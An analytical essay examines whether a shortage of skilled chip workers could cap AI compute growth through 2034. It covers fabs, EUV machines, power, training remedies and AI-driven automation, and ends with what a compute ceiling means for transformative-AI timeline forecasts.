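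A slump would remove the present shortage of chips but could cause a shortage of workers later. If chip makers stopped recruiting for two years and then returned to the pace in the mentoring model's main case, their experienced staff would grow about 6.6-fold by 2034 instead of 13-fold, because fewer people would be available to train later recruits. An industry that expands in bursts needs to keep training people in the years when it doesn't need them, but companies under pressure from shareholders may not do that.

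### Lead times, and an earlier forecast for 2030

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that computing would soon grow more slowly because larger projects take longer. Investors rarely pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. They pay for one step, see what it earns and then decide on the next. The time they have to wait depends on what each step requires:

| A lab's investment in compute | What it has to wait for | Lead time |
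|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | 6 months |
| $3 billion | A data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade of an existing fab | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new advanced fab | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI concluded that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars' worth in about 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this until about 2035. That delay would reduce average growth to about 1.5-fold a year.

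Epoch AI said in a note that it had left out the time needed to train workers. This might make little difference for a new fab, because a company can train engineers for three years during the four or five years it takes to build. It matters more for a two-year upgrade. Engineers hired at the start would still be learning when the machines were ready, so the company would need to start training people earlier, before it knew whether it would get the orders.

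A large slowdown is not yet visible. Five American technology companies planned to spend almost $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly for AI, and sales of AI computing power have kept growing about 2.5-fold a year. Some projects have also finished much faster than usual, such as xAI's Colossus data centre, which took 122 days to build instead of the normal one or two years. Still, Epoch AI made its forecast only last year, and the fab shortage of 2026 is the kind of delay it described.

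In a 2024 forecast that has held up well, Epoch AI examined whether power, chips, training data or delays inside the computers would stop training runs from growing fourfold a year until 2030. It did not treat labour as a separate limit. It judged that a run of 2e29 FLOP would probably be possible by the end of the decade, and that power would be the first obstacle, followed by chips.

That order has held so far. Power was the usual constraint in 2024 and 2025, and chips took over in 2026. Training runs are also on schedule. A run of 2e29 FLOP would be about 210 times larger than the one behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and at the recent growth rate of 4.3-fold a year, a developer would reach that size in the first half of 2030.

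Epoch AI's central estimate for power now looks low, even though it allowed for planned expansion. Epoch expected the best-supplied American AI company to have about 8 gigawatts for one training run spread over several sites in 2030. Dylan Patel expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have about 10 gigawatts each by the end of 2027, although they will use much of that to serve customers.

### Power and the people who build data centres

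If we use the same conversion as for the EUV machines, the AI chips sold in 2026 will need about 20 gigawatts of power. On the 2.5-fold trend, the chips sold in 2030 alone would need about 300 gigawatts, a quarter of all the generating capacity in the United States. Power could therefore become the tightest limit again, even though chips are the tighter limit now.

Electricity is a softer limit than ASML because companies have many ways to get it. The three largest makers of gas turbines expect to sell about 100 gigawatts over five years. They are wary of building more factories because demand collapsed after they expanded in the early 2000s. But *Thoughts on the AI buildout* points out that generation accounts for only about 7% of a data centre's cost, so AI companies could pay double for faster delivery. China makes about 1,000 gigawatts of solar panels a year. Each gigawatt of steady supply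 takes four to seven gigawatts of panels, plus batteries, so a year's output could power 140 to 250 gigawatts of data centres if nobody else bought any panels.

Getting power to the chips takes longer. Connecting a large new power source to the American grid takes over five years, so some companies generate electricity on site. A Duke University study found that existing lines could carry another 76 gigawatts if data centres cut their power use for about 22 hours a year. That extra capacity would cover only a few years of growth.

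*GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that building each megawatt of data centre takes about five person-years of work, and each megawatt of generation about six. In its scenarios, which CSIS stresses are not predictions, the United States will need 63,000 to 140,000 additional skilled workers by 2030, depending on how widely people adopt AI. The data centre estimate fits the site in Abilene, Texas, where more than 5,000 people work on a 1.2-gigawatt project.

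CSIS argues that employers can't meet this need by moving existing workers around, because apprenticeships are long and there are too few instructors. An electrician with data-centre experience can earn $80,000 to $120,000 in the field but often only $50,000 to $70,000 as a teacher.

Patel and Dean are more optimistic, at least about the next few years, and their view seems better supported at this scale. The United States has about 800,000 electricians and 8 million construction workers, so even 140,000 more workers would be a small increase, and high pay can draw people from other building work. The extra demand could still cause serious delays where several large projects compete for the same crews.

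About three-quarters of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. If that share held and the world added 200 gigawatts a year, with ASML's EUV machines as the only limit, the American portion would need about 1.65 million workers, a fifth of the country's construction workforce. A shortage of electricians could then hold back AI as much as a shortage of EUV machines, unless companies built more of their data centres abroad or assembled them from factory-made parts.

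### Which limit binds, and when

| Limit | Present size | Growth | Time to expand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | About 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 | Nearly doubled in 2025 | Less than for a new fab |
| 3-nanometre wafers | 140,000 to 200,000 a month expected by the end of 2026 | Limited by the supply of fabs | 2–4 years or more for a new fab |
| High-bandwidth memory | $35 billion in 2025 | Nearly doubled in value in 2025 | New fabs from 2027 at the earliest |
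| EUV machines | About 65 a year | 30% planned for 2027 | 12–18 months for delivery, longer to raise ASML's output |
| Power and data centres | About 20 GW for new AI chips in 2026 | Roughly doubled in 2026 | 1–3 years, or over 5 with a new grid connection |
| Experienced chip workers | About 90,000 employees at TSMC | 7% a year since 2015, perhaps 33% at most | About 3 years for an engineer |

In 2026, processor wafers and memory are the binding constraints on AI compute. TSMC's existing staff already run its 3-nanometre machines at full capacity, so hiring more engineers would add little output this year. Easing the shortage would take more fabs, which chip makers decided two or three years ago not to start building.

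By 2030, memory fabs, EUV machines and power could all be close to their limits. Patel expects EUV machines to be the tightest constraint from 2028 or 2029, which is plausible if AI spending keeps growing at its present rate. Labour shortages would then matter mostly by slowing the supply of these other inputs. A shortage of optics specialists would appear in the statistics as a shortage of machines, and a shortage of cleanroom electricians would appear as a delay in finishing a fab. Companies may understate the role of labour when they name their tightest constraint, although nobody has measured how much of any delay is due to labour shortages.

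These limits can also hide each other. CNAS notes that a company expecting to run short of power will order fewer chips, which gives chip makers less reason to expand. There are then too few chips when the power arrives. A labour shortage could be hidden in the same way, because chip makers have little reason to train people for machines that ASML can't deliver.

By 2034 companies will have had time to build almost anything they start now, and money is likely to bind before labour. Spending in 2026 is about $1 trillion for 33 million H100-equivalents, or roughly $30,000 each. That price would fall to about $3,700 by 2034 if compute per dollar keeps improving by 30% a year. Even if TSMC's workforce keeps growing at only 7% a year, under the mentoring model the industry could still add about 2.8 billion H100-equivalents in 2034. That year's additions would cost about $10 trillion, or $6 trillion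 if wafers per employee keep falling as they did over the past decade.

A shortage of chip workers would therefore limit AI computing in 2034 only if the world wanted to spend more than about 5% to 9% of its present output on it every year. Investors are unlikely to spend that much unless AI is already making the economy grow very fast. Labour could then become a serious limit, since the mentoring model's main case, in which staff grow 13-fold, would cost over $70 trillion a year.

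## What could loosen the labour limit, including AI itself

In the mentoring model, the number of experienced staff grows at a yearly rate of m/T − d. Remedies can raise this rate by letting each mentor train more recruits (m), shortening the time to competence (T) or reducing attrition (d). They can also raise each worker's output or bring in people who already have the skills. Faster training compounds over the years, unlike a one-off transfer of staff.

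### Pay, training and transfers

Higher pay works fastest by reducing attrition. New-hire turnover at TSMC fell from 17.6% in 2021 to 15.0% in 2022 and 8.9% in 2023, which Asia Business Daily attributes to larger bonuses and dividends. The model's main case leaves out recruits who quit early. If everyone who leaves in the first year wastes a training place, cutting turnover from 17.6% to 8.9% would raise growth in experienced staff over nine years from 7.6-fold to 9.8-fold. But some employees still complained about the intensity of the work, which bonuses don't change.

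Higher pay takes longer to attract new people. Morales (2026), in *US chip fabs face massive 157,000 worker shortfall*, points out that only 3% of American engineering graduates enter chipmaking despite six-figure salaries. Equipment technicians at TSMC Arizona earn much less, typically $25 to $30 an hour, or about $52,000 to $62,000 a year, according to Arizona State University. TSMC could easily afford to match the $80,000 or more that an electrician with data-centre experience can earn.

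At least one chipmaker has measurably sped up its training. According to CNN's *Everyone wants the latest chips*, TSMC used to pair each recruit with a senior engineer, but it needed a faster method when it began hiring tens of thousands of people. In June 2021 it opened a training centre with 32 machines that its instructors had taken apart for teaching. The instructors average more than 15 years of experience. TSMC reports that the centre had trained over 10,000 people by 2023 and cut the time before they could work independently by 10%.

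In the model, cutting T by 10%, from 3 years to 2.7, raises nine-year staff growth from 13-fold to 18-fold. That probably overstates the centre's effect, because a recruit who can work independently may not yet be able to teach. TSMC also doesn't explain how it measured the improvement. But one instructor can teach a whole class, which frees other engineers' time and raises m.

The results reported for American short courses are mostly completion and hiring rates. In Oregon, 299 of the 319 people who started a course called Quick Start completed it, and Intel hired 71% of those it interviewed, according to Worksystems' *Quick Start Program Graduates its 22nd Cohort*. That hiring rate leaves out graduates who never got an interview, so it isn't comparable with the figures for Arizona's course of the same name. Of 240 former students there who answered a survey, 31% had found a job in the field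 and 58% were still looking, Entrepreneur reports. Demand also mattered, and the Arizona college responded to the hiring slowdown by planning to train fewer people, according to TechEd Magazine's *Semiconductor Industry Training in Phoenix*.

Colleges are still shortening their courses. *Community colleges rush to expand semiconductor training as labor shortage looms* (Yu, 2026) describes a free 12-week programme at Rio Salado College in Arizona, where similar courses once took up to two years. About a dozen students enrolled this autumn, and each gets around 20 hours in a cleanroom. Neither this programme nor the Quick Start courses has published how long graduates take to become competent in a real fab, which is the figure needed for the model.

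Immigration can supply mentors within months if governments issue the visas. Yu reports that TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix are bringing hundreds of experienced workers from Taiwan and South Korea to their American plants. "They are here to train Americans," a consultant to TSMC Arizona told Yu. Moving them doesn't immediately increase the number of experienced workers worldwide, but that number can then grow faster if the new site has more potential recruits. That may well be true of Arizona, because Taiwan's labour pool is small and TSMC already employs much of it.

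Companies can also move engineers from other chips to AI chips, and these engineers need much less training than newcomers. Demand for AI memory is already causing this shift in the memory industry. Wallstreetcn (2026) reports a prediction by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis that this demand will halve smartphone shipments, which would free the workers who made memory for those phones to make it for AI. But a company can move each engineer only once. If AI took all advanced wafers by 2034, instead of the 60% in the mentoring model, AI chip output would be 1.7 times higher, and no other advanced chip production would be left to convert.

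Larger fabs built to a standard design should raise output per worker, because engineers who fix a fault on one line can apply the fix to identical lines. The gain would come slowly, since a fab takes three to five years to build. TSMC's wafers per employee fell between 2015 and 2025, so the extra work required by newer chips and newer sites outweighed any gain from scale.

The next table applies a modest version of each remedy to the model's main case. The sizes of these remedies are guesses, except for the 10% cut in training time.

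| Remedy | Change in the model | Time before it helps | Yearly compute output in 2034, compared with the main case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher pay | Attrition of 3% instead of 5% | A year or two | 1.2 times |
| Faster training | 2.7 years to competence instead of 3 | One to three years | 1.4 times |
| Classes and more mentors | 1.2 recruits per mentor instead of 1 | About three years | 1.8 times |
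| Transfers from other chips | 20% more experienced staff at the start | Months | 1.2 times |
| Larger standard fabs | Output per worker grows 10% a year instead of 5% | Three to five years | 1.5 times |
| All of these | | | 6 times |

Together the remedies would let yearly compute output grow almost 9,000-fold in nine years, which is more than the 3,800-fold growth of the present trend but far less than the two-million-fold growth needed for 1e36 FLOP. TSMC would also have to employ about 4.5 million people, while the SEMI Foundation projects only 2.6 million chip workers worldwide in 2030. Companies would run out of recruits before they ran out of ways to train them, so very fast growth would require far more output per worker, most plausibly through AI.

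### What AI tools do in 2026

The clearest gains are in chip design and verification. PhoneArena's *Samsung could be on the brink of a major Exynos and ISOCELL* reports that Samsung wanted to test a chip before some of its parts were ready. An AI model wrote software stand-ins for the missing parts, and engineers finished the job in about two days, when they had expected it to take over a month. That is roughly a fifteenfold speedup on one task, but if the whole chip takes two years to develop, saving four weeks shortens the project by about 4%.

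Verification also requires engineers to sort through many faults. A single round of tests can involve millions of simulations and thousands of faults. AMD's *How Agentic AI Is Reshaping Chip Design* describes AI agents that group similar faults and help engineers decide which to fix first, but AMD gives no figure for the time saved.

Deloitte and the Global Semiconductor Alliance's *Semiconductor talent transformation study* cites larger figures from companies that sell design software. Siemens claims up to ten times the efficiency and about 10% better power use, performance and chip area. Synopsys reports cutting some chips' power use by more than 10%. Sellers tend to publish their best cases, so a typical customer probably gains less. Better designs increase the computing power of each wafer but not the number of wafers, so they don't directly help a fab that lacks yield engineers.

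Measured gains inside fabs are harder to find. Intel uses generative AI to trace the causes of manufacturing faults, and the study reports savings of millions of dollars from reduced downtime. That is small compared with the $10 billion or more that a leading-edge fab costs. ASML is working on AI controls that would adjust its machines as they age or change temperature, so engineers would need to step in less often.

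TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* traces the use of AI in chipmaking for yield, diagnostics and early warning of machine failures back to the late 1970s and 1980s. Past growth in chip output therefore already includes whatever those systems contributed. A forecaster should add only the improvement that newer AI makes over them, and nobody seems to have published that figure for a whole fab.

Deloitte and the alliance also asked senior managers at chip companies to choose up to two obstacles to AI. Security was the most common choice, at 54%, because a leaked process recipe could give away years of a company's advantage. Half chose the need to train staff, 29% the risk of system failures or errors, and 23% high costs. The survey had only 56 respondents, so the true share worried about security could easily be 13 points higher or lower. Only about 11 worked at foundries, and the survey ran from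 June to August 2025, before the current generation of models.

The need for training makes AI less likely to relieve a shortage of skilled people quickly, because companies first have to take some of those people away from production to learn the tools. Siemens argues that AI moves the bottleneck from doing the analysis to understanding it well enough to trust it, which still takes an experienced engineer. Siemens sells such systems, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate this problem.

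Newer manufacturing processes may be harder for AI than older ones, because they have less history to learn from. Y.J. Mii of TSMC said in September that advanced processes have no ready-made answers, according to Chen (2026). But AI has recently solved many problems that had no ready-made answers, including famous ones in mathematics. The greater difficulty in a fab may be that checking each answer takes months of running wafers.

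### A fab engineer's case that AI would change little

The Samsung engineer quoted earlier, who builds AI systems for a fab, considered how much faster chip output would grow if AI could do all digital office work at ten times human speed.

The engineer starts from a SEMI projection that capacity for advanced chips, at 7 nanometres and below, will grow 14% a year. The engineer estimates that AI would raise this rate by 20% to 30%, to between 16.8% and 18.2%. For chips of every kind, annual growth would rise from 7% to between 8.4% and 9.1%. These figures cover the next two to three years. After three years, the world would have 8% to 11% more advanced capacity than without the AI.

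AI would do a great deal of useful work in this scenario. It would find the causes of defects, plan factories and construction, and write better courses for technicians. The engineer expects the work of process, equipment and yield engineers to go 100 to 1,000 times faster, so that office work would no longer hold anything back. (That is more than the tenfold speed in the premise, but a company could run many copies of the AI at once.)

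Physical work would then set the pace:

- Engineers would still have to run real wafers, often for months at a time, because simulation can't reliably predict which chips will fail.
- An EUV machine takes four or five months to assemble, or seven to nine including installation in the fab.
- Concrete needs about a month to reach full strength, and new equipment has to run for weeks or months to reveal faults that develop over time.

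More spending on courses can supply technicians fairly quickly, so they are not the constraint in this analysis. The engineer doesn't expect humanoid robots to help much. The only work left for them in a leading-edge fab would be maintenance and repair, and a robot that fitted the wrong seal to a machine could cause enormous losses. Even perfectly reliable robots might raise output by less than 1%.

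The analysis assumes an AI that would do experienced engineers' work, so it is compatible with a serious labour limit today, such as the lack of talent that TSMC's chief executive described to AsiaOne's reporters. If AI removed that limit, machines and test runs would still be constraints.

The engineer's numbers are less reliable than the list of obstacles. The engineer writes in one place that ASML ships about 65 EUV machines a quarter, and in another that it can make about 65 a year. ASML's plans show that the yearly figure is right. The mistake matters because the engineer would reconsider if AI helped ASML go from 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years, and at 65 a quarter ASML would already be making 260 a year.

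The engineer is 70% to 80% confident in the bottleneck analysis but calls the 20% to 30% figure a guess and doesn't derive it from the obstacles. A rough check suggests the figure is reasonable for the first few years. If capacity grows 14% a year and AI brings every new fab to full output six months sooner, the world would have about 7% more advanced chips at any given time, close to the estimate's 8% to 11%. But this is a one-time gain, and further gains would have to come from somewhere else.

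There are good reasons to expect a larger effect by 2034. The estimate covers only two or three years, which is less time than it normally takes to build a fab, so it excludes most of the fabs that AI might help to plan and build. AI could also reduce the number of test runs, even if each one still took months. If engineers normally need six three-month runs to reach a good yield, an AI that learned twice as much from each run would need only three, saving nine months.

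The analysis also leaves out better chip designs. If AI raised the yearly gain in computing speed per wafer from 1.35-fold to 1.5-fold, the same number of wafers would provide 2.6 times as much computing power in 2034. The engineer's faster growth in capacity would add only 25% to 38%, even if it lasted all nine years.

ASML's output may also be less fixed than the engineer assumes, because the company was already considering about 110 machines for 2028 without any such AI. That is still well short of 200.

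### If AI and robots build the fabs

The engineer mostly considers robots as substitutes for technicians in existing fabs. Robots could have a much larger effect if they also built new fabs, the machines inside them and more robots. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) calls this the chip production feedback loop. AI and robots produce more chips, developers use the chips to train and run better AI, and the better AI designs better robots and factories. The full version of the loop covers everything from mining raw materials to running the fab.

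This kind of feedback loop speeds up if doubling the inputs more than doubles the output. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, so output at least doubles unless raw materials run short. Any improvement in the robots' design then pushes output above double, and the next doubling takes less time. Davidson and colleagues estimate about an 80% chance that chip production would accelerate in this way once AI and robots do all the work. They describe this estimate as very rough, and it leaves out human obstacles such as regulation and war. They also estimate that production could grow about 100,000-fold before the energy captured on Earth limited it.

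The mentoring model wouldn't apply to such an industry, because a company could copy a skill from one robot to every other robot. The time to competence would shrink to the time it takes to build a robot.

However, Davidson and colleagues expect chip production to be automated last, after AI software and chip research. The work is physical and extremely varied, robotics has improved slowly, and new fabs take years to build. Even chip research may be hard to automate for a while, because much of the knowledge it requires is tacit. Engineers learn it slowly, by working under experts, and little of it is written down in a form that could train an AI.

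*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast the loop could run, using US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. If machines did all the work and the economy reinvested everything it could, physical output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Growth is slow today partly because it is pointless to build factories that nobody can staff. Binder assumes no new technology beyond AI that can do human work.

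The start would be much slower because few of the necessary robots exist and the machine tools for making them are scarce. Binder finds that total output would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two.

Binder also addresses the objection that some jobs will resist automation. If humans still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other nineteen tasks could do the remaining one. This works for tasks that most people can learn quickly, but works badly for the chip industry's rarest skills. If the remaining task were polishing mirrors for EUV machines, former accountants and lorry drivers would be little help until one of the few existing specialists had trained them.

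The input-output tables may also make chip production look too easy. They record what the chip industry buys, such as machines and chemicals, but not the year or two a fab's engineers need to reach a good yield. An economy could double its output of steel and solar panels every year while its output of leading-edge chips grew more slowly. The engineer's list of physical delays is more useful here than Binder's averages.

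Robots' limited abilities seem more likely to hold back fabs than a shortage of robots. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* puts humanoid production at about 16,000 in 2025, doubling every six months. The supply of high-precision reducers, the gears that let a robot's joints move accurately, currently caps output at about 500,000 a year. TSMC has about 25,000 technicians, so a small share of 500,000 robots could replace them all if they could do the job. Building fabs and power stations very quickly would take far more robots.

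AI could help with physical work before robots are ready. *The industrial explosion* describes a first phase in which AI directs human workers. An AI might talk a new technician through a repair that now requires a colleague with five years of experience. If this cut the time to competence from three years to 18 months, experienced staff could grow 6.4-fold in three years instead of 2.3-fold. Such guidance is probably the quickest way for AI to loosen a labour limit, because it needs no new machines and people can start with tasks where mistakes do little harm.

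### Why the date of the AI matters

A labour limit that AI can remove matters only until that AI exists and output has had time to increase. That increase takes a few months for some design work and several years for new fabs.

Suppose a shortage of workers means that the AI computing power added each year is only twice what was added the year before. AI that can do the missing work then arrives, and three years later the yearly additions start to triple each year instead. The tripling is only an illustration, but the totals show how much depends on when that AI arrives.

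| AI arrives at the start of | Faster growth begins in | World's total by the end of 2034 |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2031 | 1.6e33 FLOP |
| 2030 | 2033 | 8e32 FLOP |
| 2032 or later | 2035 or later | 6e32 FLOP |

Even if AI could replace every chip worker in 2028, the 2034 total would be about half of the 3e33 FLOP projected from the present trend, because growth would have been slow until then. If such AI arrived in 2032, it would barely change how many chips the world had by 2034.

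Forecasters who argue that a shortage of chip workers will delay transformative AI until after 2034 can't also assume that transformative AI will relieve the shortage before then. Only weaker AI, available earlier, could do that. A shortage can delay the first AI able to replace chip engineers only if it slows the supply of chips before that AI arrives. If such AI arrives in 2029, for example, a shortage of engineers that would have begun in 2031 won't have delayed it.

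Expecting AI to replace chip workers could worsen the shortage until it does. In the survey by Deloitte and the Global Semiconductor Alliance, 38% of managers named worries about job security as one of the main harms of AI to their company's culture. Students may avoid a career that takes years to learn if AI might soon do the work, and companies may avoid paying for the training. If AI arrives five years later than expected, the industry will have too few engineers during those years.

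## How a ceiling on compute changes estimates of when transformative AI arrives

A shortage of chip workers delays transformative AI only if it prevents a training run large enough to produce it. Nobody knows how large that run must be, so forecasters assign a probability to each possible compute requirement and then estimate which requirements developers could meet each year.

### Turning compute into a probability

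Forecasters estimate how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with the algorithms of a base year, then lower that estimate as algorithms improve. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast uses 2020 as its base year, according to Epoch AI's guide to the forecast.

Suppose a forecaster thinks that training transformative AI with today's algorithms is equally likely to require 1e28, 1e30 or 1e32 FLOP. A developer who can carry out a training run of 5e28 FLOP then has a one-in-three chance of success. If algorithms become 100 times more efficient, the same run is equivalent to 5e30 FLOP with today's algorithms, and the chance rises to two in three. If a chip shortage then cuts the run to a tenth of its size, the chance falls back to one in three.

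Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. In an example from Davidson (2023), *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, one operation with 2025 software is worth ten with 2020 software. The method assumes that old algorithms would have worked with enough compute, even if the amount needed was absurdly large.

### Two estimates of the requirement

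Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used the human brain as a yardstick for computing power. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders review the calculation in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*. The brain has about 1e15 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each fires about once a second. Counting one operation per firing gives 1e15 FLOP/s. Cotra raised this figure tenfold in several calculations to allow for error.

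It is harder to estimate how long a machine of that power would have to train. The bottom of Cotra's range is the computation a person does in about 30 years of learning, or a billion seconds, which comes to roughly 1e24 FLOP. The computation done by the nervous systems of all animals over all of evolution is near the top. The estimates in between are based on the amount of data that a neural network of suitable size would need.

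These middle estimates depend on how long the system must work before it gets feedback on its performance. Davidson notes that examples lasting a month take about 100,000 times as much compute as examples lasting ten seconds. Cotra's full range runs from 1e24 to 1e50 FLOP, and the forecast is a weighted average over that range.

Davidson used this distribution but multiplied its compute requirements by ten, because the target, AI that can do practically all cognitive tasks as well as a professional, was more demanding. The resulting median was about 1e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which implies about 1e35 for Cotra's target. Davidson also put the chance that the requirement exceeds all the computing done by evolution at 4%, down from 10%.

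Davidson's model adds a feedback that Cotra's lacks. In its central case, AI trained with 1e32 FLOP of effective compute can already do a fifth of cognitive tasks, and that AI speeds up research and economic growth on the way to 1e36. The forecasts therefore come out earlier than Cotra's for the same requirement:

| Requirement with 2020 algorithms | Cotra's method | Davidson's model |
|---|---|---|
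| 1e33 FLOP | 2043 | 2038 |
| 1e36 FLOP | 2050 | 2044 |
| 1e39 FLOP | 2062 | 2050 |

In Davidson's model, if transformative AI requires a thousand times more training compute, it arrives only six years later, or two years for each factor of ten. A chip shortage that made the largest training run ten times smaller would probably cause a similar delay of about two years.

Davidson's forecast also did not rely on very fast growth in chip output before AI could help. It assumed that world spending on AI computing would double about every three years and that compute per dollar would at first double at about the same pace, which together give growth of 1.6-fold a year. The main case of the mentoring model allows faster growth, at 2.25-fold a year. A shortage of that size would therefore give a forecaster who accepted Davidson's numbers little reason to push the date back, except through its effect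 in the later years, when his model has AI speeding up hardware progress.

### How fast algorithms have improved

Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts were too slow, mainly because they underestimated algorithmic progress. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, compares the forecasts with Epoch AI's data for recent years, as compiled by John Crox in 2025. According to the retrospective, Cotra and Davidson expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the measured rate was threefold. Physical compute in the largest runs grew 3.6-fold a year. Combined, these gains increased effective compute 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold growth in the two forecasts.

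Over five years, algorithms become about four times as efficient if they improve 1.3-fold a year, and 243 times as efficient if they improve threefold a year. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, the model's predicted date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra's low figure was based on a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a program from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. That means it halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement each year. Cotra assumed slower progress than this for transformative AI, because researchers can't test improvements directly on a system that nobody has built, and because such a system may need advances in several areas at once. Both reasons were sensible, but later research found that measured progress varies about tenfold between tasks and is faster on hard tasks, where more room for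 improvement remains. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Cotra had also acknowledged that algorithmic progress was the least researched part of the forecast.

Algorithmic efficiency may not keep tripling every year. If it did so from 2022 to 2034, algorithms would become about 530,000 times as efficient, a gain of nearly six orders of magnitude. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that software could raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits, so there seems to be room for this gain. It is much less certain that researchers can keep finding improvements at that pace, especially if they have fewer chips for experiments than they expected.

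Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of Cotra's method, objected to measuring progress in effective compute. He argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s to succeed, researchers would find a fundamentally different approach sooner. The retrospective concludes that they had not found one by 2026, and that progress had remained measurable in effective compute. If they do find one, it might need so little compute that a chip ceiling would be irrelevant.

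### Is 1e36 FLOP Davidson's number?

Negele and colleagues give no reason in their abstract for choosing 1e36 FLOP as the level the world is unlikely to pass. Davidson's median, which forecasters in the field know well, is the same number, but it measures the effective compute of one training run, relative to 2020 algorithms. The limit for 2034 covers all the physical operations the world's AI chips could perform.

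If all the world's chips together can't reach Davidson's median requirement of 1e36 FLOP, then no single developer can meet it without better algorithms.

The other way uses Davidson's cautious rate of algorithmic progress, which halves the compute requirement every two and a half years. A requirement of 1e36 FLOP in 2020 then falls to about 2e34 by 2034. If the world had just reached a cumulative 1e36 FLOP, the largest run would use between 7e32 and 2e34 FLOP, so a very dominant developer could just about meet the requirement. On these assumptions, 1e36 FLOP is roughly the cumulative total at which Davidson's central scenario becomes possible by 2034.

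Either explanation would account for a threshold so far above the trend in chip sales. But 1e36 is a round number and may have come from a model of how fast chip makers could train workers, so the link to Davidson is plausible but unproven.

The threshold of 1e36 FLOP is much less informative if algorithms improve faster than Davidson assumed. If they become three times as efficient each year, the requirement falls to about 2e29 FLOP by 2034, the size of training run that Epoch AI judged feasible by 2030.

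### A worked example for 2034

The following illustration uses a median requirement of 1e36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms and a standard deviation of three powers of ten, so the requirement has a two-in-three chance of falling between 1e33 and 1e39 FLOP. This median is slightly more pessimistic than Davidson's because algorithms improved between 2020 and 2022.

The chance that a run is large enough is

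Φ((log C + log A − log M) / σ)

where C is the size of the run, A is the gain in algorithms since 2022, M is the median requirement and σ is the standard deviation in powers of ten. The logarithms are to base 10. Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below the given point.

A single training run has to use much less than the world's total compute, because the chips are divided among companies, many of them serve customers, and a run lasts only months. A run of 1e34 FLOP is near the top of what a developer could manage if the world's total reached 1e36 FLOP by the end of 2034. A run of 1e31 FLOP fits the present trend, which would bring the total to about 3e33 FLOP.

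If algorithms don't improve, the larger run gives (34 − 36) / 3, or −0.67, and 25% of the curve lies below that point. If algorithms improve threefold each year for 12 years, the numerator rises by 5.7. The result is then 1.24, and the chance is 89%.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms, 2022–2034 | Run of 1e31 FLOP | Run of 1e34 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 25% |
| 1.3-fold | 11% | 42% |
| Threefold | 60% | 89% |

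Better algorithms can make up for a large shortfall in hardware. A training run of 1e31 FLOP with threefold algorithmic progress is more likely to produce transformative AI than a run a thousand times larger with 1.3-fold progress.

The table also shows that, if algorithms don't improve, limiting the largest run to 1e31 FLOP instead of 1e34 cuts the chance of transformative AI by 2034 by four-fifths. Someone who expects transformative AI soon but little progress in algorithms must also expect chip production to expand enormously. Even a world total of 1e36 FLOP wouldn't be enough for even odds, because the median requirement is a single run of 1e36 FLOP, and the world's total would have to be at least 50 times larger than that.

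With threefold progress, the same ceiling lowers the chance by 29 percentage points, compared with 20 points with frozen algorithms, but two-thirds of the original chance remains. The ceiling rules out only the scenarios with extremely high compute requirements, between about 5e36 and 5e39 FLOP with 2022 algorithms.

The phrase "some near-term scenarios" in the abstract of Negele et al. best fits scenarios that rely on brute-force scaling of compute. It fits poorly with scenarios in which automated AI research speeds up algorithms, because those need less hardware for the same result.

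### What a realistic shortage would take away

Comparing a 1e31 run with a 1e34 run exaggerates the effect of a labour shortage, because chip production isn't on course to support the larger run anyway. A fairer test is to start from the present trend and estimate how much a shortage of workers would shrink the largest run. The next table is based on the assumption that this run shrinks in proportion to the world's total compute.

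| Growth in chip output until 2034 | World's total | Largest run | Chance, algorithms frozen | Chance, threefold progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present trend | 3e33 FLOP | 1e31 FLOP | 5% | 60% |
| Mentoring model, main case | 1.4e33 FLOP | 5e30 FLOP | 4% | 55% |
| Additions only double each year | 6e32 FLOP | 2e30 FLOP | 3% | 50% |
| TSMC's staff grow 7% a year | 3e32 FLOP | 1e30 FLOP | 2% | 46% |

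With threefold progress in algorithms, the shortage takes 5 to 14 percentage points off the chance of transformative AI by 2034. That rate of progress would make up for the missing hardware in about eight months in the mentoring model's main case, and in about two years in its most severe case.

This calculation treats algorithmic progress as independent of the chip supply. In Davidson's model the two are linked, because researchers need compute to test their ideas and too little of it can slow them down. If a chip shortage also cut algorithmic progress from threefold to 2.5-fold a year for the whole period, the chance in the most severe case would fall from 46% to about 35%, a drop nearly as large as the shortage's direct effect.

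Developers can also use more compute to run a model instead of training a larger one. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. He estimates that this could shrink the training run needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000, and that including it brings the central forecast forward by about five years. The extra computation also requires chips, so a shortage would still matter, but developers wouldn't need as many for a single training run.

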